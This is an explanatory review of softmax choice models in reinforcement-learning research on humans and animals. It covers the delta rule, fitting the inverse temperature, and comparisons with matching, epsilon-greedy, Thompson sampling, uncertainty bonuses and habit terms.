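# Softmax choice rules fitted to human and animal learning data

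## What is being measured when a softmax temperature is fitted?

The softmax rule converts the values of several options into the probability of choosing each one. Psychologists and neuroscientists use it to describe how people and animals choose while learning, by trial and error, which option gives the most reward. It has one adjustable number, the inverse temperature β. When β is 0, the subject chooses at random, and as β grows, the subject increasingly favors the option that currently has the highest value. Researchers estimate β for each subject from their choices and rewards, and compare the estimates between age groups, drug conditions and psychiatric diagnoses.

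An experimenter observes only which button the subject pressed and what the subject won. To estimate β and the values the subject assigned to the options, the experimenter makes assumptions about how subjects learn and how they choose, then searches for the parameters that best fit these observations.

### The tasks

Most of the data come from bandit tasks, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. A subject repeatedly picks among options with unknown payoffs and sees what each pick earns. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) bases its tutorial on a very simple case with two machines, 1,000 picks, and a prize of 1 or nothing. One machine pays on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. Once a subject has learned which machine pays more often, they have little reason to pick the other.

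In a "restless" bandit task the payoffs drift, so there is always some reason to recheck the other options. The data behind *Using deep learning to predict human decisions* come from such a task, which Bahrami and Navajas ran online. Each of 965 people played 150 rounds with four options, whose payoffs started between 0 and 98 points. In a reversal task, the better option switches abruptly and without warning, and the subject has to infer the switch from a run of bad outcomes.

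In all these tasks, what a subject knows on trial 50 depends on the 49 earlier choices and on luck, so no two subjects face quite the same trial 50. Averaging over subjects therefore loses much of the information. Wilson and Collins give this as a reason modelling is so popular in research on learning.

### From rewards to values, and from values to choices

The standard model of learning is the delta rule. It gives each option an action value, Q, which is the learner's current estimate of the reward that option will bring. After an outcome r, the value of the chosen option moves part of the way towards it:

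Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the value. Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger (2017), in *Developmental Changes in Learning*, illustrate the rule with ice cream. Someone who expects chocolate to be worth 0.6 and gets a taste worth 1 has a prediction error of 0.4. With α = 0.3 the expectation rises to 0.72. With α = 1 it rises to 1, and the value depends only on the latest outcome. Intermediate learning rates average over past outcomes, giving older ones less weight. At α = 0.3 the latest outcome from an option has a weight of 0.30 in its value, the one before it 0.21, and the one before that about 0.15.

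The softmax rule then turns values into choice probabilities. For option k among any number of options,

P(k) = exp(βQ_k) / Σ_i exp(βQ_i)

The exponential keeps every term positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two options the formula reduces to a logistic, or S-shaped, function of the difference in value:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q_A − Q_B)))

Softmax choice probabilities depend only on the differences in value between options, so adding ten points to every option changes nothing. Franke and Degen, in *The softmax function*, suggest reading β through the odds, since the odds of choosing A over B equal exp(β(Q_A − Q_B)). If β = 3 and A is worth 1 more than B, the odds are about 20 to 1. If A is worth only 0.1 more, they are about 1.35 to 1, and the learner picks A 57% of the time. The rule therefore predicts that mistakes should be common when the options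 are close in value and rare when they are far apart. As β tends to infinity, the rule becomes greedy choice, which always takes the option with the highest current value, even if the difference is tiny.

A β value means little without the scale of the rewards. A β of 3 for prizes of 0 or 1 describes the same behaviour as a β of 0.03 for prizes of 0 or 100, so Lockwood and Klein-Flügge (2020), in *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour*, advise putting values on comparable scales before interpreting the parameter. Notation also varies. Many papers divide the values by a temperature τ, so that β = 1/τ and a high τ means noisy choice. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* instead multiplies the values by τ, which makes τ an inverse temperature even though the paper calls it a "temperature".

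### Four choices, worked through

Suppose a learner with α = 0.3 and β = 3 faces two machines, A and B, and starts with both values at zero. The learner picks A and wins, picks A again and gets nothing, then tries B twice and wins both times.

| Trial | Q_A | Q_B | P(A) | Choice | Probability of that choice | Reward | Prediction error | Updated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | A | 0.500 | 1 | +1.00 | Q_A = 0.30 |
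| 2 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.711 | A | 0.711 | 0 | −0.30 | Q_A = 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.652 | B | 0.348 | 1 | +1.00 | Q_B = 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.433 | B | 0.567 | 1 | +0.70 | Q_B = 0.51 |

On trial 2, for instance, the difference in value is 0.30, β times the difference is 0.9, and the probability of choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.9)), or 0.711. The learner chooses A and gets no reward, which lowers the value of A by 30% of 0.30, or 0.09. On trial 3 the learner picks B, the lower-valued option, which has a probability of about a third under the rule.

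The likelihood of the whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of the four choices made: 0.500 × 0.711 × 0.348 × 0.567 ≈ 0.070. With these parameters, the model does slightly better than tossing a fair coin on every trial, which would produce the same four choices with probability 0.0625.

### Running the calculation backwards

In a real experiment, researchers know the choices and rewards but have to estimate α and β. Maximum-likelihood fitting repeats the calculation above for many pairs of α and β and keeps the pair that makes the observed choices most probable.

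With α held at 0.3 in the example, the likelihood rises from 0.0625 at β = 0 to a peak of just over 0.070 near β = 2.6, then falls to 0.037 at β = 10. It falls because of trial 3, where the model with β = 10 gives the switch to B a probability of only 0.11, which lowers the product. Raising α also changes the fit. At β = 3, the likelihood is 0.105 with α = 0.6 and 0.186 with α = 0.9. The best fit is at the edge of the range, with α = 1 and β growing without limit, where the likelihood approaches 0.25. A learner with these parameters remembers only the last outcome from each machine, always takes the better one, and breaks ties at random, which happens to match all four choices. This estimate is not believable, because four trials cannot distinguish a learner like the one in the table from a perfectly greedy one with a short memory. Experiments therefore run to a hundred trials or more. Wilson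 and Collins treat an estimate at the limit of its permitted range as often, but not always, a warning sign.

In a long experiment, the product of several hundred probabilities is too small for a computer to handle accurately. Fitting programs therefore add up the logarithms of the probabilities, usually with the sign reversed so that the best fit has the lowest total. Less probable choices add more to this total. A choice to which the model gave a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22, one at 0.2 adds 1.61, and one at 0.01 adds 4.61. A few choices that are nearly impossible under the model can therefore greatly lower the fitted β.

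With two parameters, a program can check a grid of parameter values. Larger models need an algorithm that climbs from a starting guess and may stop at a local peak. In *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions*, Reverdy and Leonard (2015) show that the log-likelihood has a single peak, under mild conditions on the data, if the experimenter knows the options' values and only β is unknown. This guarantee doesn't hold in a learning task, where the options' values depend on α. Researchers usually start the search from many random points and keep the best result. Some also use hierarchical fitting, which estimates all subjects together so that the group's distribution constrains each individual's estimate. *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* used this method for its softmax fits to a reversal task.

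Parameter recovery tests whether the fitting procedure can work. Researchers simulate choices from known parameters, fit the model to those choices, and compare the fitted parameters with the true ones. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for their two-machine task, with 1,000 trials each time. The fits recovered β most accurately when its true value was between 1 and 10. Above that range, behaviour is close to greedy, so the data hardly distinguish one large β from another. Even within the range, α and β can partly compensate for each other. Wilson and Collins call a successful recovery a best-case scenario because the simulated subjects do follow the model. Real people and animals may not, in which case β describes how closely their choices follow the values that the delta rule computes, which may differ from the values they actually assign to the options.

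### Where the rule came from

The formula predates its use in learning research. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed, as an axiom of choice, that the odds of picking one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If a person picks tea over coffee two times in three, the ratio of tea to coffee should stay at 2 to 1 when juice is added to the menu. It follows that each option can be assigned a positive strength, and that the probability of choosing it is its share of the total strength of the available options. Writing the strength as exp(βQ) gives the softmax rule.

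Economists came to the softmax rule through transport planning. Daniel McFadden, drawing on Luce and the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, developed the multinomial logit model in the 1960s and 1970s to predict choices such as whether to commute by car or by bus. As McFadden recounted in Access Magazine, his team tested the model by forecasting use of San Francisco's BART railway while it was under construction. The official forecast gave BART about 15% of work trips, McFadden's team forecast 6.3%, and the actual share in 1975 was 6.2%. McFadden admitted that the team had been partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated how far people would walk to public transport. The probabilities in this setting came from differences in taste between travellers, not from learning or slips.

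In reinforcement learning, where programs learn from reward, the same formula became a way to keep a program from settling too early on whichever action was rewarded first. The word "temperature" comes from physics, where the formula describes how particles spread over energy levels. The name "softmax", meaning a softened maximum, is mostly credited to John Bridle's work on neural networks around 1990.

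Rescorla and Wagner introduced the delta rule to the study of animal conditioning in 1972. It gained much credibility in the 1990s, when recordings from monkeys suggested that dopamine neurons signal something very like a prediction error. Montague et al. (1996) used a theory of that signal to predict how people would choose in a simple card task. *A Computational Role for Dopamine Delivery in Human Decision-Making* (Egelman, Person and Montague, 1998) compared 66 people with a network built on the dopamine model in simple decision tasks, and found that they allocated their choices similarly. Fitting such models to individual subjects then became routine. Nathaniel Daw's chapter *Trial-by-trial data analysis using computational models* (2011) explains the technique and its pitfalls of interpretation. The softmax rule is still a common choice, even with many options. *Predicting continuous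 outcomes* applies it to people's predictions on a scale from 0 to 100, which allows 101 possible responses.

Preference-learning algorithms, which infer what a person wants from their choices or ratings, also commonly assume the softmax rule. They take the rule as given and solve for the values. If people's choices depart from the rule systematically, the algorithm can count the departure as a preference, so the laboratory evidence on softmax bears directly on how far to trust the inferred values.

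### Error, exploration or sensitivity

If a subject's values for two machines have settled at 0.8 and 0.2, and the subject still picks the worse machine one time in five, the softmax formula gives a β of about 2.3. The formula doesn't explain why the subject sometimes picks the worse machine, but researchers have proposed several explanations.

One possibility is error, where the subject means to take the better machine but sometimes fails. Franke and Degen describe a mechanism in which a fresh random disturbance shifts the value of every option at each decision, and the subject takes whichever then looks best. If the disturbances follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the high side, and their spread is 1/β, the choice frequencies match the softmax rule exactly. This is called choice noise because it enters when values are turned into a choice and leaves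 the values unchanged. The Gumbel assumption is rather specific, and ordinary bell-curve noise does not give the same formula. A good fit cannot confirm the assumption in a two-option task, because Yellott (1977), in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that other noise distributions give the same probabilities for choices between pairs.

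In a weaker version of this reading, the formula reflects what the researcher doesn't know. Suppose three options are worth 0, 0.5 and 1, and a subject earns 0.75 on average. Many sets of choice probabilities would produce that average, and softmax with β ≈ 1.67 gives the most random one (the one with the highest entropy), with probabilities of about 0.12, 0.27 and 0.62. A researcher who knows the average but nothing about the source of the noise therefore adds the fewest assumptions by using softmax.

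The same mathematics can also describe exploration as a strategy. A subject who wants a certain average income but suspects that the payoffs may change has reason to vary their choices as much as that income allows. Franke and Degen present this only as an informal rationale, but *A new model of decision processing in instrumental learning tasks* notes that researchers often interpret β in these terms, with higher values meaning more exploitation of what the subject already knows. According to *Reviewing explore/exploit decision-making as a transdiagnostic target for psychosis, depression, and anxiety*, studies of bandit and reversal tasks may also score exploration without a model, as the number of times a participant picks the option with the lower chance of reward. That score would count choices made through inattention as exploration. The softmax formula contains nothing about how well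 the subject knows each option, so it can represent at most random exploration, in which choices become more variable overall.

Other researchers read β as sensitivity, meaning how much a given difference in value matters to the subject. Someone who barely values the points in a computer game may see clearly which machine is better but not care much. Papers in this tradition sometimes call the parameter "reward sensitivity". Bolenz and colleagues describe it as an individual's sensitivity to differences between action values. They include both noise in selection and values too indistinct to tell apart, so in practice this reading overlaps with the reading of β as error. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, gives a more formal version, in which the parameter measures how closely choices conform to a standard of rational decision, whatever process produced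 them. Helzner applies this version to two language models, but it could equally be applied to a person.

These readings lead to different predictions about what would change the subject's behaviour. Larger prizes should help someone who did not care, and a guarantee that the payoffs will never change should help someone who was exploring, but neither might do much for someone whose attention slips. A standard bandit task includes no such manipulation, and the formula is the same under every reading, so any given record of choices is equally likely under each. Bolenz and colleagues accept that conventional models and tasks cannot establish whether variable choices are deliberate exploration or random.

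## Does softmax predict choices better than other choice rules?

Softmax implies that the odds of choosing one option over another depend only on the difference between their values. Other choice rules make the odds depend on the ratio of the values, on which value is higher, or on how well the subject knows each option. Softmax describes people's choices clearly better than a rule based only on which value is higher. Adding the subject's uncertainty about the options to softmax often improves the fit further.

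### Matching and epsilon-greedy choice

Probability matching means choosing each option in proportion to how often it is rewarded. Suppose a person guesses which of two lights will come on next, and one light comes on 70% of the time. A person who matches guesses that light 70% of the time and is right on 58% of trials, compared with 70% for someone who always guesses it. In a bandit task, a matching rule chooses option A with probability Q_A / (Q_A + Q_B).

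The psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed a different rule, the matching law, in 1961 after experiments with pigeons. Under this law, the share of an animal's choices that go to an option equals the share of its rewards that come from it. The two kinds of matching conflict in an ordinary bandit task. Suppose machines A and B pay on 70% and 30% of plays. A subject who picks A 70% of the time gets 84% of their rewards from A, which breaks Herrnstein's law. With these machines, the law holds only for a subject who always picks the same one.

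An epsilon-greedy subject takes the option with the highest value, except on a fraction ε of trials, when they pick at random from all the options. With two options and ε = 0.1, half of the random picks land on the better option, so the subject takes it 95% of the time. *Exploration*, a review of the field by Fox, Dan and colleagues (2020), instead defines ε as the probability of taking the worse of two options, so the subject would take the better one 90% of the time.

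The table shows how often each rule picks the better option, A. The value of β is set so that softmax gives the same result as probability matching in the second row.

| Values of A and B | Probability matching | Softmax, β = 2.12 | Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 55% | 55% | 95% |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 90% | 84% | 95% |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 64% | 70% | 95% |

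Epsilon-greedy choice is easy to tell from matching and softmax because its error rate stays the same however far apart the values are. Matching and softmax are harder to tell apart because they predict almost the same choices when the two values add up to 1 and are close together, as in many experiments. A better test is to add the same amount to both values, which moves matching towards 50% but leaves softmax unchanged. Doubling both values also separates the rules, because it makes softmax choose the higher-valued option more often but leaves matching unchanged.

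### Rules that use uncertainty

A subject may have played one machine forty times and another only twice. The rules above don't account for this difference, but two others do.

In Thompson sampling, the subject has a range of plausible values for each option, draws one value at random from each range, and takes the option with the highest draw. Speekenbrink (2019), in *Identifiability of Gaussian Bayesian bandit models*, describes this as choosing each option with a probability that matches its probability of being the best. Suppose machine A has paid on two of three plays and machine B on one of three. If the subject started with no idea of the payoff rates, there is a 76% chance that A is better, and Thompson sampling picks it 76% of the time. After seven wins in ten plays for A and three in ten for B, both percentages rise to about 96%. A subject who uses Thompson sampling settles on the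 better machine as evidence builds up, but one who matches choices to payoff probabilities keeps playing both.

Upper-confidence-bound rules add a bonus to the value of each option in proportion to the subject's uncertainty about it, and then take the option with the highest total. The name comes from the fact that value plus bonus marks the top of the range of plausible values. The original rule leaves nothing to chance, which no human subject could live up to, so researchers usually put the totals through a softmax:

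P(k) = exp(β(Q_k + φσ_k)) / Σ_i exp(β(Q_i + φσ_i))

Here σ_k is the standard deviation of the subject's belief about option k, and φ is the size of the bonus. If φ is 0, the rule is ordinary softmax. If φ is negative, the subject avoids options they are uncertain about.

### Four drifting slot machines

In *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006) compared three of these rules: epsilon-greedy, softmax, and softmax with an uncertainty bonus. Fourteen people each made 300 choices in a brain scanner, playing a restless bandit task with four slot machines that paid between 1 and 100 points. Each machine's average payoff drifted over time, and single payoffs varied around that average with a standard deviation of 4 points.

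All three models learned values with a Kalman filter, which is similar to the delta rule but also tracks uncertainty. Uncertainty about a machine falls when the subject plays it and grows when they don't. The learning rate rises with uncertainty, so a surprising payoff from a machine they haven't played recently changes its estimated value a lot.

Softmax fitted clearly better than epsilon-greedy choice. The paper's *Supplementary Methods* (2006) compare the models on all 4,161 choices using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Epsilon-greedy scored 4,269.8, softmax 4,051.3, and softmax with a bonus 4,055.4. The typical (geometric mean) probability given to each observed choice was 0.365 under epsilon-greedy and 0.385 under softmax, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. The gain per choice is small, but over thousands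 of choices it is overwhelming evidence for softmax over epsilon-greedy.

The fitted parameters show why softmax predicts choices better. The average β was 0.112 per point, and the average ε, the probability of choosing each of the three machines that are not the best, was 0.121. If the machines are worth 60, 55, 40 and 30 points, softmax with this β chooses them 58%, 33%, 6% and 2% of the time. Epsilon-greedy with this ε chooses the best machine 64% of the time and each of the others 12%. It therefore predicts that people give up 30 points as often as 5, which they plainly do not.

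The best-fitting uncertainty bonus was practically zero, so it made no difference. I would not read much into that for people in general, because the sample was only fourteen, but the fitted learning model is a bigger problem than the small sample.

The fitted model implies that subjects expected the average payoffs to drift by about 51 points per trial, when the true figure was 2.8. A learner with that belief replaces more than 99% of its old estimate with the latest payoff, and is very unsure even about a machine it has just played. A bonus based on such estimates is a poor test of how people respond to realistic uncertainty.

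When Daw and colleagues fitted each person separately, the bonus improved the fit for about half of them, but it was negative as often as positive. The researchers suspected that it reflected a tendency to repeat choices.

This comparison left out Thompson sampling, in which a learner chooses each option with the probability that it offers the highest reward. Speekenbrink and Konstantinidis (2015), in *Uncertainty and Exploration in a Restless Bandit Problem*, tested it on data from a similar task with drifting payoffs and found that a substantial number of participants chose this way.

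Softmax also predicted choices better than epsilon-greedy in a different task. In *Multiple and subject-specific roles of uncertainty in reward-guided decision-making*, Paunov, L'Hôtellier and colleagues studied 56 people choosing between two options whose average payoffs changed abruptly. Softmax gave the choices left out of the fitting an average probability of 0.708, compared with 0.650 for epsilon-greedy.

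Some choices may still ignore value. Fox and colleagues cite a study that measured the human choice curve without assuming its shape, and the curve looked like a blend of softmax and epsilon-greedy. *Human complex exploration strategies are enriched by noradrenaline-modulated heuristics* tested similar blends by adding an epsilon-greedy component and a bonus for novel options to more elaborate models. *Cortical Microstructural Variations Correlate With Individual Differences in Gamified Exploration–Exploitation Behaviours*, which uses the same task, reports that Thompson sampling with both additions predicted held-out choices best in earlier work.

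A fixed ε may be too simple even for these choices. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* reports that animals made more apparently careless choices when the sensory evidence was less certain, and few when one option was certain to be rewarded. Thompson sampling predicts this pattern, unlike a constant rate of inattention.

### Matching in monkeys

In tests of Herrnstein's law, unlike most bandit tasks, a reward that becomes available at an option stays there until the animal collects it. If an option has a 10% chance of gaining a reward on each trial, the chance that one is waiting rises to 65% after ten trials without a visit. An animal that occasionally visits the poorer option is therefore likely to find a reward, so splitting choices between the options is a sensible way to forage.

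Sugrue, Corrado and Newsome (2004), in *Matching Behavior and the Representation of Value in the Parietal Cortex*, used this scheme with two rhesus monkeys, which looked at one of two colored targets to earn juice. The relative payoffs of the colors changed without warning, and the monkeys' choices followed quickly. The researchers described these choices with a local version of the matching law, in which the probability of choosing a color is its share of the juice earned recently, with older rewards counting less.

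That description depends on the ratio of recent earnings, so it conflicts with softmax. The same group later reanalysed the data in *Linear-Nonlinear-Poisson Models of Primate Choice Dynamics* (Corrado, Sugrue, Seung and Newsome, 2005) and found that the difference in recent earnings, passed through an S-shaped curve as in softmax with two options, described the choices better than the ratio did.

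Lau and Glimcher (2005), in *Dynamic Response-by-Response Models of Matching Behavior in Rhesus Monkeys*, reached a compatible result with two other monkeys. Once the monkeys had adjusted to a new payoff ratio, the ratio of their choices was less extreme than the ratio of reward frequencies. Lau and Glimcher modeled individual choices by adding the effects of past rewards and past choices to get the log odds of the next choice. This is softmax with an extra term for the animal's habits, and the model fit well only with that term. Because the model assumed a logistic curve, the reanalysis by Corrado's group is better evidence for the curve's shape.

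An animal can therefore show matching over a whole session while choosing by softmax on each trial. Matching describes the proportions its choices settle into under a particular payoff scheme, and softmax can be part of the process that produces them. Four monkeys are too few to show that the same curve holds for animals generally.

### How uncertainty moves the choice curve

Uncertainty bonuses and Thompson sampling both make a subject try unfamiliar options, but they change the choice curve in different ways. The choice curve plots the probability of choosing A against the difference in value between A and B. Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration*, used this to test both rules with a single equation:

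P(A) = Φ(w1·V + w2·RU + w3·V/TU)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that equals 0.5 at zero and 0.84 at one. V is the value difference, Q_A − Q_B. RU is the relative uncertainty, σ_A − σ_B, and TU is the total uncertainty, √(σ_A² + σ_B²). The three weights are fitted to the choices.

When w2 and w3 are zero, choice probability depends only on the value difference, and the curve is almost identical to a two-option softmax with β about 1.7 times w1. A nonzero w2 adds an uncertainty bonus.

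The last term comes from Thompson sampling. If the subject draws a value for each option from a normal distribution, the difference between the two draws has mean V and standard deviation TU. A's draw is therefore higher with probability Φ(V/TU), which is the equation with w1 and w2 set to zero and w3 set to one. Gershman's hybrid model combines all three terms.

A bonus shifts the curve sideways by adding a fixed amount to one side of the comparison, so a subject prefers the less familiar option even when the values are equal. Thompson sampling flattens the curve, because dividing V by a larger number brings every probability closer to 50%. The midpoint stays at V = 0, since dividing zero still gives zero. The table gives the probability of choosing A under each rule, with w1 and w2 set to 0.2 for the bonus rule.

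| V | σ_A | σ_B | Uncertainty bonus | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 84% | 81% |
| 5 | 8 | 8 | 84% | 67% |
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 8 | 4 | 96% | 71% |

Gershman (2018) ran two experiments. In one, participants chose between an option with variable payoffs and an option that always gave the same payoff. In the other, both options had variable payoffs. The choice curves shifted and changed slope, and the hybrid model fitted best.

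A later design separates the two effects more cleanly by labelling each machine "safe", meaning that its payoff never varies, or "risky". Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras (2018) used this design in *Dopaminergic genes are associated with both directed and random exploration*, with 116 people who each played 30 pairs of machines for ten trials per pair. Swapping which machine is risky reverses the relative uncertainty but leaves the total unchanged. This swap shifted the curve towards the risky machine without reliably changing its slope. Pairs of risky machines and pairs of safe machines differ in total uncertainty, and the slope differed between them without a reliable shift in the curve.

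The value difference alone had a BIC score of 13,493. Adding the bonus lowered this to 12,874, and adding the Thompson term as well lowered it to 12,689. The Thompson term alone scored 17,262, far worse than the value difference alone. This is probably because total uncertainty is almost zero once a subject has tried two safe machines, so pure Thompson sampling allows hardly any mistakes. People still make mistakes in that case, so a model seems to need some variability that does not depend on uncertainty, like the kind softmax describes.

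Another possible explanation for the change of slope is that risky machines are harder to learn about, so subjects' value estimates may be less accurate when both machines are risky. Gershman and Greshake Tzovaras acknowledge this and point to the hybrid model's better fit. But that model takes its values from an ideal learner, so its better fit does not fully rule out this explanation.

Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, repeated the safe and risky design with 31 people in a scanner. The hybrid model again fitted best. The sideways shift was clear, and the fitted weights imply that participants valued one extra point of uncertainty about as much as one extra point of expected reward. The change of slope was weaker (p = 0.07). Across these studies, the evidence for an uncertainty bonus is somewhat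 firmer than the evidence for Thompson sampling.

### Why reward and uncertainty are hard to separate

Safe and risky labels are useful because reward and uncertainty are confounded in ordinary bandit tasks. People mostly choose the option they think is best, so they know most about the good options and least about the bad ones. Suppose a subject has played A forty times and B ten times because A seemed better. If individual payoffs are equally variable for both options, the subject's estimate of B's average payoff is twice as uncertain as the estimate for A. When the subject next picks B, researchers can't tell whether the choice was a random slip or a deliberate attempt to learn more.

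Experimenters can also force some of the choices, so that subjects learn about options they would otherwise have avoided. In the Horizon Task, the forced choices come before the free ones. Paunov and colleagues alternated eight free choices with four forced ones throughout their experiment.

A tendency to repeat choices can look like avoidance of uncertainty, because subjects are usually least uncertain about the option they chose last. Tuzsus, Brands and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners*, allowed for this when they fitted 21 models to the choices of 31 men in a four-armed restless bandit task. Each model used one of two learning rules, and the models differed in their bonuses for uncertainty and for repetition. The best model used a Kalman filter, an uncertainty bonus and a tendency to repeat choices from several trials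 back.

This time the uncertainty bonus was reliably positive. For the median participant, one point of uncertainty was worth 1.32 points of expected payoff. The task closely resembled that of Daw and colleagues, so they may have missed the bonus because the habit of repeating choices hid it. The 1.32 figure depends on the researchers' assumptions about how fast and how noisily payoffs vary. Speekenbrink showed that multiplying all the variances in such a model by the same number, and shrinking the bonus to compensate, does not change the predicted choices.

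The bonus also varied widely between people, from −2.01 to 5.40 in Tuzsus and colleagues' data. Paunov and colleagues found similar variety in their own task, where some people sought uncertainty and others avoided it. On average, people avoided it slightly. These differences persisted when the same people returned on another day, so they were more than fitting error. A study with few participants could easily find a positive bonus, a negative one or none, depending on who took part.

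The same person's response to uncertainty may also change with the situation. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* reports that people seek out uncertain options up to a point but avoid them when overall uncertainty is very high, a switch that no fixed value of φ or w2 can describe.

Plain softmax can predict choices nearly as well as a richer rule and still misdescribe why people make them. Paunov and colleagues' basic model included expected reward and a tendency to repeat choices. Adding uncertainty and reactions to recent surprises raised the average probability of held-out choices only from 0.708 to 0.718. Removing expected reward from the full model lowered that average by about 0.07.

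### The choice of competitors

A model comparison ranks only the models the researchers included. Daw and colleagues, for instance, left out Thompson sampling. All 21 models in Tuzsus and colleagues' reanalysis used softmax to turn values into choices, so their results show which additions to softmax help, but not whether a different rule would have predicted choices better.

Which model predicts choices best can depend on which models are compared. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* compared models in which people explore to seek novelty, information gain or surprise, and one with none of these motives. The novelty model did best by a wide margin, followed by the information-gain model. In many bandit tasks, the least familiar option is also the most uncertain, so if no novelty model is included, a model with an uncertainty bonus may fit well because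 people are seeking novelty.

The learning rule matters too, because it supplies the values that the choice rule uses. If those values are wrong, a choice rule can fit better than others by compensating for the error. Fox and colleagues point out that some models without option values still fit choices in bandit-like tasks well.

Tuzsus and colleagues also tested how well their best model predicts behaviour in absolute terms. They simulated choices from it and counted how often these matched participants' real choices. The median agreement was 67%, with a range of 39% to 90% across participants, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. Even a correct model would not match every choice if people choose partly at random, so the remaining third could be real randomness, or it could contain patterns that none of the 21 models was built to capture.

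## How much orderly behaviour does the softmax model treat as noise?

When a choice does not fit the values in a softmax learning model, the model treats it as random. Someone who pressed A, B, A, B for a whole session, ignoring the payoffs, would be perfectly predictable, yet the fitted β would be close to 0. Real subjects also have habits, memories and ways of searching that the delta rule leaves out. To find out how much of the apparent noise is orderly behaviour, researchers fit more flexible models to the same choices. If a flexible model predicts new data better, at least some of it is.

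### The pull of earlier choices

The best-known omission is perseveration, the tendency to repeat a choice whatever its reward. The simplest remedy is to add a constant to the value of the option that the subject chose last. A negative constant describes a subject who tends to switch. A choice kernel extends the idea to older choices by giving each option a trace, C, which grows when the subject picks that option and fades when they pick another:

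C_k ← C_k + α_c(1 − C_k) if the subject chose k, and C_k ← C_k − α_c C_k if not

P(k) = exp(βQ_k + β_c C_k) / Σ_i exp(βQ_i + β_c C_i)

This is the delta rule with the choice in place of the reward. The weight β_c sets the strength of the habit, and α_c sets how quickly old choices fade. With α_c = 0.3, three picks of A in a row raise its trace from 0 to 0.66. With β_c = 2, equal option values and B's trace still at 0, the subject picks A again 79% of the time.

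Leaving out the habit term distorts the estimate of β, upwards or downwards depending on the task. Suppose a subject with β = 3 chooses between options worth 0.7 and 0.2, and habit shifts the log odds by 1.5 towards the option chosen last. The subject then picks the better option 95% of the time after choosing it and 50% of the time after choosing the other.

If the payoffs change so often that the last choice is equally likely to be either option, the subject picks the better one 73% of the time overall. A model without the habit term would give a β of about 1.95. If the payoffs never change, habit keeps the subject on the better option, which they pick 91% of the time, and the same model gives a β of about 4.7. The subject decides the same way in both tasks, but the second estimate is more than twice the first.

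These figures assume the values are known. In a real fit, other parameters can absorb part of the habit's effect. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, notes that perseveration can be mistaken for a difference between learning from good outcomes and learning from bad ones.

Omitting a habit term may sometimes distort the other parameter estimates only mildly. In simulations for *Artificial neural networks for model identification and parameter estimation*, a model without one still recovered the other parameters of habit-prone subjects reasonably well. But those subjects learned by Bayesian inference rather than the delta rule, and recovery was measured by the correlation between true and fitted parameters, which would miss a shift that affected every subject alike.

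### A network as a benchmark

Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of what softmax models miss, reported in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*. They collected 617,871 choices from 862 people, who played an online restless bandit task with four options paying 1 to 100 points. The payoffs drifted much as in Daw and colleagues' task, but each person got a new payoff schedule in each block of 150 trials.

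The researchers compared 48 hand-built learning models. The best had six parameters: the usual α and β, a rate of forgetting, a pull towards the last choice, a starting value and a constant bias in the updates. They mainly compared it with a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from trial to trial and learns what to keep in it. They trained the network to predict people's choices rather than to win points. They used 690 people for training, 86 for tuning and another 86 for the final test.

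They also built three models between these extremes, giving each one more freedom than the last.

| Model | What it can use | Prediction of new people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | Nothing | 25% |
| Best hand-built model | Delta rule, forgetting, last choice | 60.6% |
| Free update rule | The same information, combined in any way | 60.8% |
| Context model | Also the values of the other options | 65.4% |
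| Memory model | Separate memories of past rewards and past choices | 68.3% |
| Recurrent network | Anything in the past rewards and choices | 68.3% |

The percentages that Eckstein and colleagues call predictive accuracy are the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the choices people actually made, not the share of choices it guessed correctly. On the logarithmic scale used for fitting, the average penalty per choice falls from 0.50 for the best hand-built model to 0.38 for the network. About a quarter of the unpredictability left by the hand-built model was therefore orderly behaviour that the model had missed.

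That quarter is probably too high for a model fitted to each person separately. The hand-built model had to use one α and one β for everybody. A network can adapt to each player during a block, so some of its advantage may come from differences between people. Eckstein and colleagues concluded from further analyses that these differences do not explain their main results, but they accept that the differences may contribute.

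All of these models, including the network, use softmax to convert scores into probabilities. The improvement came from better scores, so it is evidence against the delta rule and its usual additions, not against softmax.

### What the memories contained

Replacing the delta rule with a small network hardly helped. The network learned a very similar rule, in which the new value rose almost linearly with both the reward and the old value. The hand-built model was missing information about the past.

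The memory model closed the gap with two sets of memory variables, one for rewards and one for choices. The most important reward variable tracked the person's current sensitivity to reward, rising slightly after large payoffs and falling slightly after small ones. When it was high, a small difference in payoff produced a large difference in value. The effect is much like that of a β that changes within a session, and fitting a single β averages those changes away.

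Other reward variables tracked the last few payoffs or their long-run level. The same payoff also produced a higher value late in a block than early in it, which can move a player from trying options to sticking with one.

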